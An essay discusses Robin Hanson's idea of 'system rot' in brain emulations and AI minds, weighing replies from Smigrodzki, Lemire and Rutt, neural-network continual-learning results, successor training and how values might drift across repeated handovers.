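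Restoring flexibility might not require a deep understanding of the brain. Researchers have already weakened the molecular brakes on learning in adult animals, and an em's engineers might get a similar effect by changing a few numbers in the emulation. They could test many settings on copies and keep the best one, if they were willing to experiment on minds that think and feel as people do. Hanson imagines a time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available, and a tweak that kept minds flexible would be valuable in a competitive em economy.

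The same tweak might also make old memories easier to overwrite. A 150-year-old engineer who could learn like a child but had forgotten engineering would be no more useful than a young copy.

Rafal Smigrodzki proposed a more ambitious repair on the Extropy mailing list in June 2016. He thought an em could isolate its most important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest. He believed that human brains are minor variations on one design and organise themselves according to a few principles, so engineers would have far less to understand than one might expect from the number of connections. He also considered the brain highly modular, because a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass large parts of the nervous system and still move a limb.

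In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson replied that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles would be enough without masses of other detail. He compared the task to studying dozens of old financial programs from their machine code alone and working out a generic program that could do the same jobs. He said old statistical programs that learn from data would be just as hard, and also mentioned the limited success of refactoring.

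Hanson is right that the electrodes prove little, because detecting a signal to move an arm is much easier than finding everything in a brain that depends on a particular memory. But later experiments on neural networks support part of Smigrodzki's case. Continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn, and it works without anyone knowing what the network's units represent. It does nothing to prevent forgetting, however, so it might not protect a memory that an em valued but rarely recalled.

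In Overcoming Bias' *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson later distinguished what a brain learns during a lifetime, which seems to rot slowly, from the evolved systems it learns with, which show little sign of rot. Software that people write rots faster. This is surprising, because he also considers brains less modular than software, and elsewhere he blames rot on lost modularity. His explanation is that brains use scarce space and energy, so evolution couldn't keep adding new code as programmers do. It had to organise existing code more compactly, which made the code tangled but well integrated.

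That explanation lacks direct evidence, but Hanson suggests a test. If he is right, code written by other software should rot faster than code written by people. A reader replied that programmers already regenerate such code whenever its specification changes, and rarely edit it by hand. This is weak support, since programmers may regenerate the code because it is easy, even when editing it would also work.

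If only the learned part rots, repairing an old em will be awkward, because the experience that makes it rigid also makes it more valuable than a young copy.

Hanson guesses on Overcoming Bias that engineers will eventually be able to redesign brains substantially, and that this might end the era of brain emulations. He adds that the era could last longer than one would otherwise expect if engineers first have to find designs that don't rot.

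Other AI systems may make ems unnecessary before then. Jim Rutt told Hanson on The Jim Rutt Show that there would be little point in building ems if another kind of human-level AI arrived first, since it could have advantages such as a working memory that might hold 100 items, compared with about seven for people. Hanson answered that ems need only be best at some jobs. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that ems would stay competitive partly because artificial software rots faster. Partly for that reason, he raised his estimate of the chance that his book will be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. But he told Rutt that human-level AI was two to four centuries away at the rate of progress AI researchers reported. Language models have improved since then, making it much more likely that other AI will come first.

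### A mind that improves for ever

By the same reasoning, Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that he suspects some visions of superintelligence "have not sufficiently considered system rot". People with these visions expect a simple, general learning algorithm to produce a mind far more capable than any human, which would improve itself indefinitely, preserve its values and rule the universe.

In his 2015 reply to Hanson, Lemire expected the opposite. He saw no reason why an artificial intelligence couldn't be immortal for all practical purposes, and thought older ones would be better at most things than younger ones. He thought their progress would slow unless the environment changed, but that they could keep learning without losing flexibility. He thinks people already replace parts of what they know. He once taught himself a way to check whether a number is divisible by 7, then learned a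 much better one while teaching his son, and can now barely remember the first.

An old AI could be better at most things, as Lemire expects, and still be slow to learn something that has just become important. In the experiments on neural networks, standard training led to this kind of slowness, but remedies that took little extra computation kept small networks learning through thousands of tasks. So Hanson is right that we can't assume a digital mind will keep learning forever, but rot in today's networks doesn't show that none could.

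A mind that improved itself would also have to change its own design repeatedly without breaking what already worked, as well as learn new tasks. OpenAI Five kept working through more than twenty such changes, but nobody knows whether the thousandth change would be harder than the twentieth.

A superintelligence could avoid the problem by training a successor from scratch and handing over its work. On *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson says that society similarly stays healthy by replacing old firms, and that half the firms in the S&P 500 weren't in it 20 years ago. He also argues that a system can last for ages only if some level of it doesn't rot. In a line of retrained models, that level might consist of the training program, the data and the tests that each new model has to pass.

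A training program is also software, and it could rot if its owners patched it for every generation. It could also improve, as it did between OpenAI Five and its replacement, Rerun. Successive fresh models or em copies could therefore keep becoming more capable even if each one became rigid. This answers the practical part of Hanson's objection, but it replaces one eternal mind with a series of minds that may not all share the same goals.

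### Keeping values the same

Values could change at every replacement. A typical em experiences a century in about five weeks, so a line of ems that each worked for that long would complete 20 careers in two years. Suppose each successor has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's values, whatever happened at earlier handovers. The chance that the original values survived 20 handovers would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. After 100 handovers, it would be about 37%.

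These losses accumulate only if each successor gets its values from the one before. If every replacement is a copy of the same saved original, the hundredth copy starts out with the same values as the first. But it knows nothing of the previous 99 lifetimes, so someone has to teach it about the world it will work in. Each copy needs more teaching than the last, and the teaching may change its values.

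Hanson told Horgan that ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", so ems made from new scans of young people would have mostly the same range of desires as other people. But they wouldn't necessarily share the particular commitments of the ems they replaced, such as loyalty to a firm or a promise to its founders.

A model trained from random weights starts with no values, so its developers have to instil them again through alignment training, which Ji and colleagues found easy to undo. Developers could test every new model's values with the same tests, but old tests may not cover the situations a more capable model will meet.

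Rigidity might even help a mind keep its original values, because experience hardly changes it. But it may still apply those values badly when the world changes. An em that had promised never to deceive customers might keep the promise for a century, then fail to recognise deception in a new kind of sale. Its owners could restore its ability to learn, but that might also make its values easier to change.
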